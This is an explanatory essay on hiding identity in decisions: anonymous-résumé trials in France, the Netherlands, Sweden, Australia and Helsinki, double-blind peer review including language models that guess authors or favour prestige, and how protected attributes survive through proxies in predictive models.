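*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, by Behaghel and colleagues, offers two explanations: the firms that volunteered were unusual, and anonymity kept recruiters from making allowances for weak points in a minority candidate's file.

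There is good evidence that the participating firms were unusual. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that participating firms that received ordinary résumés were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that had declined to take part. A firm strongly prejudiced against minorities has little reason to join a scheme that would stop it from acting on that prejudice.

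Firms well disposed to minority candidates still interviewed them slightly less often than others because their files looked weaker. Recruiters who couldn't see who the candidates were rated these files well below the rest, which explains the 13-point gap under anonymity. With ordinary résumés, recruiters made up most of the difference by treating minority candidates favourably, and anonymity removed only this favourable treatment.

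Part of that treatment concerned gaps in work histories, which were more common among minority candidates. According to J-PAL, participating firms gave these gaps and other negative signals less weight when the candidate belonged to a minority. Suppose a recruiter normally takes off 10 points for a career gap, but only 4 if the candidate lives in a neighbourhood with few jobs. Half the candidates from such neighbourhoods have a gap, and a fifth of the others do. With addresses visible, each group loses 2 points on average. With addresses hidden, the recruiter can't tell whose gaps to discount and takes off 10 points for every gap, so candidates from those neighbourhoods lose 5 points on average and the others still lose 2.

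The two explanations are compatible. Selection explains why these particular firms were so favourable to minority candidates, and the career gaps show one way they favoured them. The firms may also have given minority candidates a flat bonus, whatever was in the file. Looking only at candidates with unbroken careers would separate this bonus from the allowance for gaps, because these candidates have no gaps to excuse. If anonymity still hurt the minority candidates among them, that would point to a flat bonus. The finding about career gaps supports the allowance, though a recruiter who simply wants to interview more minority candidates might do it by forgiving their gaps.

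It also matters whether the allowance was a bias or good judgement. If a two-year gap reveals less about ability when the candidate faces discrimination or lives where there are few jobs, a recruiter who knows the context will judge more accurately. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) argues more generally that hiding names can raise a group's representation and improve the quality of the people selected if evaluators use names to indulge a prejudice, but may make selection worse if names carry real information about quality. Orchestras largely avoid this loss of context, which can harm the group that redaction was meant to protect.

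The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of this trial. The evidence did not fully support that decision, because the trial measured the effects of anonymity only at firms that volunteered, while the law would also have covered the 38% that declined. The firms that declined were less likely to interview minority candidates in the first place, so anonymity might have helped those candidates. J-PAL notes that a compulsory scheme could have had quite different effects.

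### Nijmegen and Gothenburg

For six months from August 2006, the Dutch city of Nijmegen ran a trial that included every new vacancy in the city administration. Recruiters couldn't choose whether to take part or which group to join. Recruiters in the treatment group received applications without names, email addresses or other markers of ethnicity. In *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities?*, Bøg and Kranendonk (2011) found that with ordinary applications, a typical majority candidate had to send about 6 applications to get one interview, while a comparable minority candidate had to send about 13, a statistically significant gap. They detected no gap with anonymous applications.

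Researchers can also use the anonymous group to test a common objection to studies of discrimination, which is that minority candidates got fewer interviews because their letters or résumés were weaker in ways the researchers hadn't recorded. If so, the gap should have persisted when recruiters read similar files without names. The gap widened in France but disappeared in Nijmegen, which suggests that the names were responsible in Nijmegen. However, that trial covered only six months of hiring in one city, so it may have been too small to detect a remaining gap.

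Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans studied public-sector hiring in three districts of Gothenburg, Sweden. According to Bøg and Kranendonk's summary, non-Western immigrants were 8.9% less likely than others to get an interview under the ordinary procedure, and women were 6% less likely than men. (These appear to be percentage points.) Anonymity raised both groups' chances by about 8%. The design was weaker than Nijmegen's. The districts chose for themselves whether to anonymise, and their advertisements mentioned the experiment, which may have changed who applied. Candidates for the anonymous jobs also filled in a special form, so recruiters in the two groups had different information about experience and education as well as identity.

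A more recent Dutch study, by Lieselotte Blommaert and Marcel Coenders, followed over 7,000 applicants from 2015 to 2018. Blommaert's own employer, Radboud University, describes the results as "convincing signals" that more objective application procedures reduce inequality, but "more objective" could include other changes besides removing names.

### The Australian shortlists

The Australian trial that critics of the orchestra study cited is the clearest case of judges who favoured the group in question. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to read 16 résumés for an imaginary senior post and shortlist five. One group of reviewers saw numbers instead of names. The other two groups saw names, with the sexes swapped between them, so the candidate called Gary Richards in one group was Wendy Richards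 in the other. Every résumé therefore appeared with a man's name, a woman's name and no name, so differences in the candidates' quality do not affect the comparison.

A woman's name made a résumé 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the anonymous version, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. Both differences were tiny, though significant at the 1% level. Reviewers picked five of sixteen candidates, so the average chance was about 31%, and a 2.9% increase raises that to about 32%. Eight of the candidates were women, so women would lose about one place in every 14 shortlists if names were removed. The summary report has no standard errors, but if the three groups were equal in size and every reviewer picked exactly five candidates, the standard error of that one-percentage-point rise would be about 0.3 percentage points.

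The effects for minority candidates were larger but less certain. Reviewers were 22.2% more likely to shortlist the Indigenous woman when they could identify her, the only difference for a minority candidate that was significant at the 5% level. When candidates were identifiable, human resources staff were 41.4% more likely to shortlist minority women, and reviewers at one agency were 55.4% more likely to shortlist minority men. But the largest of 14 agency estimates will usually overstate the true effect, and reviewers in some agencies did not significantly favour women or minorities.

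The anonymous résumés serve as a blinded baseline, but comparing shortlists with that baseline can't show why reviewers favoured women. Every shortlist had five places, so any gain for women was a loss for men, and a reviewer who likes to promote women would produce the same numbers as one who is prejudiced against men. Hiscox and colleagues call the pattern "subtle affirmative action", which is a reasonable reading given the public service's official efforts to promote women.

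The more serious weakness is that the shortlist was imaginary and the reviewers knew they were in a study, so favouring a woman had no real consequences. Hiscox and colleagues did check some of this. A later survey found that participants' views on diversity resembled those of other staff at their level, and excluding the few who guessed the study's purpose left the results unchanged. They still recommend a trial in real recruitment. They also mention earlier Australian research in which researchers sent fake résumés to employers with entry-level vacancies and found discrimination *against* ethnic minorities. Recruiters in the same country can evidently have opposite biases, depending on the employer and the job.

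### What the sign of the effect means

Let G be the number of percentage points by which a group trails other candidates in interviews or shortlisting. Then

G(with names) = G(without names) − b,

where b is the advantage the group gets from being identifiable. If recruiters hold a candidate's identity against them, b is negative. Hiding the names removes b and leaves the gap that the rest of the file produces. The table works out b for four of the results. The figures for Nijmegen, Gothenburg and Australia are approximate.

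| Trial and group | Gap with names | Gap without names | Advantage from names (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, minority candidates | 2.4 | 13 | +10.7 |
| Nijmegen, minority candidates | 9 | none detected | −9 |
| Gothenburg, non-Western immigrants | 9 | 1 | −8 |
| Australia, women | −2 | 0 by design | +2 |

On these figures, the redaction stopped recruiters from using names in every case. This helped groups whose names had counted against them and hurt groups whose names had counted in their favour. In the Australian trial, women were shortlisted less often because the redaction removed the small advantage their names had given them. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the employer wants identical résumés to be treated equally, which the redaction achieved, or wants more women in senior posts, which it made slightly harder.

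The IZA World of Labor review *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* covers Germany and Canada as well as the countries above. It concludes that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination only where discrimination is high, and warns that they can hinder affirmative action.

A result of zero is harder to interpret than a change in either direction, which is good evidence that the removed details had been affecting decisions. Zero could mean that recruiters had no bias to remove, or that some favoured the group and others penalised it, so the effects cancelled. It could also mean that the redaction failed because recruiters worked out candidates' backgrounds from a school, a language or a volunteer job, and carried on as before. Asking recruiters to guess each candidate's background would help show whether the redaction had failed.

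### Helsinki's compulsory pilot

The French result may have depended on volunteers, but recruiters couldn't decline the scheme that the City of Helsinki ran from February to December 2020. It covered 13 job titles, including administrative assistants, youth workers and planners. Human resources staff prepared summaries without the candidate's name, address, age, language skills or place of study, and managers used these to choose whom to interview.

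Helsinki's summaries stated how long a candidate had worked but not the dates, so managers were much less likely to spot a career gap. The French résumés seem to have left gaps visible while hiding the details that might have excused them. Helsinki's summaries hid both, which should have reduced this problem, although motivation letters stayed in the file and may have mentioned interruptions.

*Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compared the 13 job titles in the pilot with the city's other jobs, before and during the pilot. Relative to other applicants, those with foreign-sounding first names became 4.9 percentage points more likely to get an interview (standard error 2.9) and 7.2 points more likely to get the job (standard error 1.5). Before the pilot, they had trailed by about 4 points on both measures. The estimated changes for women relative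 to men were −2.2 points for interviews (standard error 3.3) and 0.1 points for jobs (standard error 2.2).

There are reasons to trust the 7.2-point estimate less than its standard error suggests, though it is almost five standard errors from zero. Before the pilot, the 13 job titles had drawn only 930 applicants. About a tenth of them had foreign-sounding names, and 0.7% of those, or about one person, got the job. Competition also increased during the pilot, from 19 applicants per opening to 28, and the share of all applicants who got a job fell from 4.3% to 2.2%. The success rate for foreign-sounding names was already close to zero and could hardly fall, so a drop in everyone else's chances would narrow the gap even if managers treated foreign names the same as before.

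Kanninen and colleagues could verify the city's anonymisation for only 44 of the 99 recruitments in the pilot. They rightly counted all 99 to avoid selection bias, but this means they measured the effect of being in the pilot, not of anonymity alone. Information about who got the job was also missing much more often in the pilot group than elsewhere. In a simpler calculation, the share of new hires with a foreign-sounding name rose by 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.6. The pilot probably helped these applicants, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

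The city advertised that applications for these jobs would be anonymous. This allows a test of the idea, raised about orchestras, that redaction works partly by encouraging people to apply. Applications rose by 5.7 per opening (standard error 2.7), but the share from people with foreign-sounding names fell by 2.8 percentage points (standard error 2.0), while women's share rose by 5.9 points (standard error 3.5). If the announcement encouraged people to apply, they weren't mainly people with foreign-sounding names, the group the city had in mind. Kanninen and colleagues suggest that some applicants may have taken the announcement as a sign that the workplace had few foreign staff.

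After the pilot, Helsinki let managers choose whether to anonymise, and they did so in fewer than 2% of recruitments. Those who did were younger than other managers and more likely to be men and native Finnish speakers. This confirms that a voluntary scheme attracts a particular kind of recruiter, as Behaghel and colleagues supposed. The city had no measure of each manager's bias, however, so it is unknown whether the volunteers favoured minorities.

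### From the interview to the job

In all the trials that involved real jobs, recruiters learned who the candidates were by the time of the interview. A candidate's chance of getting the job is

P(job) = P(interview) × P(job | interview),

and anonymity directly affects only the first factor. IZA World of Labor warns that it may simply postpone discrimination until the interview, where it would appear in the second factor.

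In France, anonymizing applications also widened the gap in hiring between minority and other candidates, by 3.7 points. This is about a third of the change at the interview stage, roughly as expected if about one interview in three led to a job and interviewers did nothing to compensate. J-PAL gives no standard error for this figure either.

In Gothenburg, the gain in interviews carried through to hiring for women, whose chance of getting the job rose by about 7%, but not for immigrants. Employers may have discriminated against immigrants later in the process instead, or the trial may have been too small to detect an effect on hiring. Under the ordinary procedure, immigrants had trailed by 8.9% in interviews but only 2.1% in hiring. Closing the hiring gap completely would therefore have added few immigrant hires, and a trial in three districts could easily miss a change that small.

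Nijmegen had a similar pattern even without anonymity. Minority candidates were about half as likely to get an interview, yet Bøg and Kranendonk found no statistically significant difference in job offers per application. For offer rates to be equal, minority candidates would have to succeed at interview about twice as often as the others. Their estimated success rate at that stage was higher, but not significantly. Bøg and Kranendonk suggest that recruiters held minority candidates to a higher standard when choosing whom to interview, so those they interviewed were stronger on average. Interviewers may also have favoured them.

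If the higher bar is the explanation, removing names could equalise interview rates and still leave offers almost unchanged. The additional minority candidates interviewed would be those recruiters had previously considered borderline, and borderline candidates seldom get the job. A rise in interviews without a rise in hires is therefore weak evidence that interviewers discriminate. The higher bar would still be unfair, since candidates who need 13 applications to get an interview spend longer looking for work than those who need six.

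In Helsinki, by contrast, the estimated gain in hiring was at least as large as the gain in interviews. Managers could see the names when they made hiring decisions, so anonymity can't have directly changed how they chose among the people they interviewed. They knew that the job they were filling was part of the pilot, which may have made them more careful. The two estimates are also close enough that chance could explain the difference.

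Helsinki is also the only one of these trials for which the researchers report how the new employees fared. If names had carried useful information, managers who couldn't see them should have made worse choices. Over roughly the first year, people hired through the pilot earned about €220 more than expected from the comparison, on an average of about €24,000, and stayed almost exactly as long as expected. But the standard error on earnings was about €1,400, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 13%. Pay and length of stay are also crude measures of job performance, especially at a city government, where pay probably depends more on the post than on the person.

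## Papers and proposals reviewed without the authors' names

Removing the authors' names from a paper's first page leaves other proxies for their identity in place. Specialists know who works on which problem, authors tend to cite their own earlier work, and an early version of the paper, called a preprint, may already be online under their names. These proxies make authors easier to identify from a paper than a violinist is from an excerpt.

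In single-blind review, referees know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the referees are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Authors' names can reveal their fame, employer, sex and nationality.

### How names affect referees

For its 2017 meeting, the computer science conference WSDM divided its referees at random into two groups and let only one group see authors' names and employers. The organisers assigned each of the 500 papers to two referees from each group. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, then modelled the recommendations of the referees who saw the names. In simplified form,

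odds of a positive review = exp(α + βq + γw).

Here q is the paper's quality, estimated from the blind referees' scores, and w is 1 if the paper has a famous author and 0 otherwise. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by exp(γ) = 1.63, which would raise a 30% chance to 41%. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top technology company. It was 0.78 for papers with a female author, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.1.

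In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed that this test can detect a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose that famous authors write better papers on average and that referees ignore names. Two blind referees measure quality only roughly (the correlation between their scores was 0.38). If a famous author's paper and an unknown author's paper get the same blind score, the famous author's is probably better, because its score is more likely to be too low. The two referees who see the names will then tend to prefer it, and their preference will appear in the model as an effect of fame. In some simulations without any bias, the test detected bias at least half the time. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that the test can't establish that the WSDM referees were biased, not that they were unbiased.

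Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem by giving every referee the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, and the team kept it off the internet until all the reports were in. The table covers the referees whose invitation named no author.

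| Name on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Comparing each named version with the anonymous one separates the benefit of a famous name from the penalty for an obscure one. Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 13 to 38), and Inoua's raised it by 17.2 points (roughly 4 to 30).

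This is strong evidence that referees use names, but it comes from one paper and two names. The names may also suggest different national origins. The penalty also depended on how the journal recruited referees. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

Less extreme contrasts probably have smaller effects. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by Rebecca Blank, in which the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Hiding the names made no significant difference to authors from the top or bottom universities, but authors from mid-tier universities did better when referees could see their names.

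### Observing time on the Hubble telescope

Astronomers compete each year for time on the Hubble Space Telescope by submitting proposals. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reports that from 2001 to 2012, 23.5% of proposals led by men succeeded, compared with 18.6% of those led by women. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the competition, responded by removing names in stages. It took the leader's name off the front page, then reduced first names to initials, then listed the team alphabetically so that referees couldn't easily tell who led it. It didn't hide the whole team until 2018, when it also told applicants to describe their earlier work without identifying themselves.

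Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 proposals from 16 rounds. Men's lead shrank from 5.0 percentage points before the changes to 2.4 points after. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.1 to 5.1 points. Only the last of the five "after" rounds was fully anonymous, so the result mostly concerns the partial measures used in the other four. Neill Reid of the institute told Berkowitz that "nothing changed" with those measures.

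In the first fully anonymous round, women had a success rate of 8.7% (12 of 138) and men 8.0% (28 of 351), according to Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*. With one fewer success, the women's rate would have been 8.0% too. The round also excluded small proposals, which was unusual, and Reid thought it premature to draw broad conclusions. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men again had the higher success rate in the next three rounds.

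Berkowitz puts the gap between men's and women's success rates at about one percentage point under anonymous review, compared with five before. Some of that narrowing could come from a lower overall success rate. If women succeed 79% as often as men, they trail by about 5 points when the men's rate is 23.5%, but by less than 2 points when it is 8%.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of anonymity from the effects of other changes made at the same time. In the round before full anonymity, Johnson and Kirk sat in on the panels and reported that almost half of the discussions focused partly on the applicants. Referees' preliminary grades showed no gender bias that year, but the final decisions still favoured men. When the institute hid the names, it also appointed "levelers" to step in if a discussion moved away from the science, and they may have contributed to the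 improvement.

Tomkins and colleagues report that the journal *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers with female first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001, but that critics found a similar increase at comparable journals that hadn't switched. The increase might therefore have happened without the change in review.

Astronomers who had never led a successful Hubble proposal accounted for about 5% of the winners in the decade before anonymous review and 30% under it. The mix of applicants may have changed, since junior astronomers had told the institute that anonymity might encourage them to lead proposals. Teams could also have put junior members in charge once a famous leader no longer helped.

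Newcomers already made up about 30% of the winners at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, and anonymity had no obvious effect on their share. But Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process*, found that the most regular applicants lost their usual lead in the rankings in 2019, when ALMA still listed the team but shuffled the names to hide the leader. Proposals from East Asia still ranked below average after ALMA hid the names completely in 2021, so referees had probably been reacting to something in the proposals.

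ALMA also began having applicants review each other's proposals in 2021, and Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, say that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of anonymity. East Asian proposals have since moved up the rankings, but the improvement began a year after ALMA removed the names and then grew, which suggests that something other than anonymity caused it.

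### How often referees identify the authors

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked referees at three computer science conferences whether they thought they knew who any of the authors were and, if so, to guess their names. The table covers 2,819 reviews. A guess counts as correct if it names at least one author.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
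|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a guess | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Share of those guesses that were correct | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Reviews with a correct guess | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Papers that at least one referee identified | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Acceptance rate, no guesses | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Acceptance rate, at least one correct guess | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Acceptance rate, only wrong guesses | 23% | 25% | 25% |

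Referees who guessed a paper's authorship were usually right, but most didn't guess. Accuracy would presumably have been lower if every referee had had to guess, because people tend to volunteer a guess when they have a clue. Self-described experts guessed more often than other referees but weren't significantly more accurate than knowledgeable non-experts. Leakage was also uneven across papers, with 13% of the papers at PLDI attracting 40% of the guesses.

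When ASE asked referees what had informed their guesses, 75 responses mentioned the paper's topic, 31 an obvious reference to earlier work, data or code, and 21 having read a draft or reviewed the paper before. Better editing could remove the obvious references but not the topic.

It is harder to tell whether correct guesses changed decisions. At ASE, acceptance rates were about the same with or without a guess. At OOPSLA and PLDI, papers whose authors nobody tried to guess were accepted less often than papers with a correct guess, but at PLDI, papers with wrong guesses were accepted about as often as those with correct ones. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that referees more readily associate good work with researchers they know, in which case the paper's quality prompted the guess. But a referee who wrongly believes that a prominent researcher wrote the paper may favour it as much as one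 who is right. Comparing the scores that guessers and non-guessers gave to the same paper would at least hold its quality constant.

### How well language models identify the authors

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models only a paper's title and abstract and a list of five candidates, one a real author and four others who worked on similar topics. The models' training data ended in 2023, and the researchers filtered out papers that had appeared as preprints before 2024, so the models had to infer the author rather than recall the paper. The better model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the real author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, given the same task with five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

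Gloire and Mitra call this a nearly fourfold improvement, but random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the hundred human answers had been random, a score of 11% or lower would occur only about once in 80 tries. The researchers who guessed also put the real author among their top four only 61% of the time, when chance would give 80%. The difficulty of the task could explain scores at chance, but something else must explain scores below it. Perhaps they recognised some of the wrong candidates and favoured them. It is safer to compare the model with chance, and it was right about twice as often as random guessing would be.

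Accuracy depends heavily on the list of candidates. When the four wrong candidates came from a broad mix of fields, the model's accuracy rose to 69%. With a more closely matched set of experts, the accuracy of the other model, Llama 3-70B, fell from 40% to 37%. When Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. A model would therefore give more help to a referee who already suspects a few people than to one who has no idea who the author is. Both models ran offline and are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so these figures probably understate what a referee could now achieve.

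A model can also recognize an anonymized paper from its training data. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could name who wrote six out of ten recent journal articles without internet access. The articles had come out after its training ended, but preprints and press coverage had already circulated with the authors' names. The model could no longer identify any authors once the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

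### When the referee is a language model

Howell and colleagues then used these altered papers to test whether the model responds to names as human referees do. They attached 40 invented authors and four real universities to each paper and asked for a recommendation 50 times per combination, 80,000 times in all. Another 500 requests named no author and served as the blinded baseline. Showing any author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The size of this effect is less certain than one would expect from 80,000 responses, because the baseline is small.

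Papers attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, also scored lower on quality than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effect of prestige on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The score a language model prints can understate its bias. Before printing a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a paper that gets a 6 may have been close to getting a 7. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as referees favoured highly ranked institutions, and that biases were more pronounced when measured with these probabilities instead of the printed scores.

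A model can sometimes infer who wrote an anonymous paper, and it can respond to an author's identity when given it. Neither finding shows that it responds to an identity it has inferred, just as a model that can recognise its own writing does not necessarily favour it. Researchers could test this with Howell and colleagues' materials by submitting the recognisable and altered versions of each paper anonymously and checking whether the scores for the two versions differ more for famous authors than for unknown ones. The alterations would have to leave the paper's apparent quality unchanged.

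### How much leakage anonymity can tolerate

If a visible name adds b percentage points to an author's chances, and a share r of referees identify the author when the name is removed, the remaining advantage is roughly r × b. Smith's name added 25.6 points. If referees had identified him at PLDI's 19% rate of correct guesses, he would have kept an advantage of about 5 points. This assumes that referees who guess the name react as strongly as those who see it, but doubt probably weakens the reaction. Several of PLDI's referees might have identified an author if they had tried, but anonymity still protects authors from referees who don't try.

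That protection weakens as authors become easier to identify. A web search already shows who wrote most papers that have a preprint, and the American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011 partly for this reason. Language models can also identify, within seconds, who wrote papers that were never online. If r rose to 60%, Smith would keep about 15 of his 25.6 points.

Journals can ask referees not to look up who wrote a paper, and Huber and colleagues point out that anonymising the paper at least lets referees choose not to find out. A language model that recognises a paper from its training data may be unable to avoid identifying the authors.

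## Dropping a protected attribute from a predictive model

Orchestra jurors, recruiters and referees had already formed their habits before anyone hid names from them, but a model that predicts loan defaults or scores job applicants usually learns from data after engineers have deleted the column for race or sex. It can still pick up past discrimination from the remaining columns.

In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini showed that removing every discriminatory attribute from a dataset isn't enough to prevent discrimination if someone has background knowledge about the remaining attributes. One of their concerns was redlining, in which a lender refuses loans to whole neighbourhoods. If most of a district's residents belong to an ethnic minority, a rule that rejects everyone from that district has much the same effect as one that mentions ethnicity.

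Dwork and colleagues called the general problem redundant encoding and pointed out that an encoding can have an effect even if no one knows it exists. They cite an informal study of Facebook that used the preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own answer from his profile would not hide his interest in men.

### How a penalty survives

Call the past outcome Y, the protected attribute A and all the other inputs X. If an algorithm minimises squared error and has plenty of data, its prediction for an applicant approaches the average outcome among people with the same inputs. With A in the data, that average is E[Y | X, A]. Without A, it is

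E[Y | X] = P(A = 1 | X) · E[Y | X, A = 1] + P(A = 0 | X) · E[Y | X, A = 0].

Once the attribute is dropped, the prediction is a weighted average of the predictions for the two groups, where each group's weight is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to it. This follows from how averages work, so the model need not be programmed to guess an applicant's group or contain a separate step that does so. If past outcomes carried a penalty for group 1, each applicant gets a share of that penalty, and the share grows with how strongly their other inputs suggest group 1.

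Suppose two groups are equal in size and quality, and past assessors took 10 points off everyone in group 1. The inputs record quality, along with one proxy that has nothing to do with quality. The proxy is present in 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Of every 100 people with the proxy, 80 belong to group 1, so their average penalty was 8 points. Among people without the proxy, the average penalty was 2 points. A model fitted without A therefore takes off 8 points when the proxy is present and 2 points when it is absent. On average,

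- group 1 loses 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points;
- group 0 loses 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points.

Dropping A reduces the gap from 10 points to 3.6, but it also shifts some of group 1's penalty onto group 0. A fifth of group 0 now lose 8 points because they resemble members of group 1.

The surviving share of the gap, 36%, equals the R-squared of predicting A from the remaining inputs, which is the proportion of the variance in A that the best prediction accounts for. To see why, write p for P(A = 1 | X) and π for group 1's share of the population. The average of p is E[p²]/π in group 1 and (π − E[p²])/(1 − π) in group 0. The difference is

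(E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(p) / Var(A) = R².

In the example, p is 0.8 for half the population and 0.2 for the other half, so Var(p) is 0.09, Var(A) is 0.25, and the ratio is 0.36. The result holds for groups of any size and any number of proxies, provided that the groups are equal in quality, the inputs record that quality, and everyone in group 1 suffered the same penalty. Under those conditions, the more accurately the attribute can be recovered from the inputs, the more it influences the decision.

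Ten weak proxies can together preserve almost as many points as the single strong one. In this example, each is present in 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and the proxies are independent of one another within each group. One weak proxy alone has an R-squared of 0.04 and would preserve 0.4 of the 10 points. All ten have a combined R-squared of about 0.30 and preserve 3 points. With a hundred such proxies, even an ordinary linear regression would preserve about 8 points.

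A lender who reviews inputs one at a time would find ten columns that each look harmless, and deleting any one would hardly change the total.

### Keeping the attribute in order to remove it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy in which the lender keeps A in the data when fitting the model, then sets A to its population average for every applicant when making predictions. In the equation above, this replaces the weight P(A = 1 | X), which varies with the applicant's inputs, with P(A = 1), which is the same for everyone.

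In the example with one strong proxy, a model that includes A assigns all 10 points to A. It gives the proxy no weight, because within each group the proxy is unrelated to past scores. Setting A to 0.5 for everyone then subtracts the same 5 points from each person's score, and the gap disappears. Pope and Sydnor say their method eliminates proxy effects while preserving accuracy better than an outright ban on contentious variables such as zip codes. A zip code stays in the model, but its weight reflects only how it relates to the outcome among people of the same group.

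A developer might still reject the corrected model because it predicts the old, biased scores less accurately. In the example, the penalty gives it a root-mean-square error of 5 points, compared with 4 for the blind model. But the corrected model ranks people exactly by quality and the blind model doesn't, so anyone who tests them only against the biased scores will pick the wrong model.

The remedy depends on strong assumptions, including that the coefficient on A captures only the unwanted penalty. If group 1 actually defaults more often for reasons that the other inputs don't record, the coefficient will include that difference too, and averaging it away will make the predictions less accurate. Anti-discrimination law sometimes requires this loss of accuracy, but the lender should be aware of it.

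For setting A to its average to remove the penalty, the penalty must also have been attached to A itself and been the same for everyone in the group. If past assessors marked down members of a rowing club regardless of sex, the model will too, even with sex in the data, and setting everyone's sex to the average won't change that. Now suppose assessors took 15 points off members of group 1 who had a career gap and 5 points off those who didn't. Even if the model allows for this difference, setting A to 0.5 leaves a 5-point deduction for every career gap, which hurts group 1 if its members have more of them. Score differences between groups that come from real differences in other inputs, such as income, also remain.

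Building the model raises a legal problem because the lender has to use the protected attribute. US lawyers call a decision based on such an attribute disparate treatment. The finished formula passes one obvious test for this, since two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. Tschantz mentions the idea that training on an attribute may be acceptable even when classifying people by it isn't. But Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, an article on fair-lending law, calls it "questionable" whether a lender may include a protected characteristic to reduce disparities. She adds that several legal scholars have recently argued that the law permits more of this than people usually assume.

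### When dropping the attribute widens the gap

In the example so far, past outcomes were biased and the record of quality was accurate. Gillis describes a lender with the opposite problem. Ability is equally common among white and minority borrowers, and people with more ability default less. The lender can't observe ability, so it relies on whether applicants went to college. Colleges have discriminated against minority applicants, so the lack of a degree is weaker evidence of a minority borrower's ability. In her simulation, the two groups' predicted risks were closer when the model included race.

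As a hypothetical example, suppose there are equal numbers of white and minority applicants, and half of each group has high ability. The default rate is 5% for high-ability applicants and 25% for the rest. Every high-ability white applicant went to college, but only half of the high-ability minority applicants did, and no one with low ability went. Overall, 21% of applicants without a degree default. A race-blind model applies that rate to everyone without a degree, so it predicts an average default rate of 13% for white applicants and 17% for minority applicants, although the actual rate is 15% for both groups.

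A model that includes race predicts a default rate of 25% for white applicants without a degree and about 18% for minority applicants without one. Its average prediction for each group is 15%, which matches the true rate. Dropping race therefore creates a 4-point gap in average predictions between groups that default equally often. If minority borrowers were only a tenth of the population, the gap would be 4.8 points, because the blind model's prediction for applicants without a degree would be based almost entirely on white applicants. The French recruiters had a similar problem when they could no longer make allowances for career gaps.

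Pope and Sydnor's method doesn't help here, because race was correcting a biased measurement and setting race to its average removes that correction. Everyone without a degree then gets a predicted default rate of about 21.7%, and the gap grows slightly to 4.2 points.

Dropping A doesn't change the predictions if people with the same inputs have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. The two predictions in the mixture are then equal, so their weights don't matter, even if the inputs reveal A perfectly. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The test result is associated with race, but it predicts sickle-cell anaemia because of how the disease works. A model that has the result gains little or nothing from knowing the patient's race.

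| What is wrong with the data | Gap if the model includes A | Gap after dropping A | Gap with A set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores carry a 10-point penalty | 10 | 3.6 | 0 |
| College attendance understates minority ability | 0 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping a protected attribute can reduce a gap between groups, create one, or have no effect. The predictions of the model trained without it are not enough to show which has happened.

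### What mortgage records reveal

Gillis tested redundant encoding on real mortgage applications from Boston, using data from the city's Federal Reserve Bank with about 40 variables per application. She removed one protected characteristic at a time and tried to predict it from the rest. She measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. She got 0.84 for whether applicants were above the area's median age, and 0.9 for marital status.

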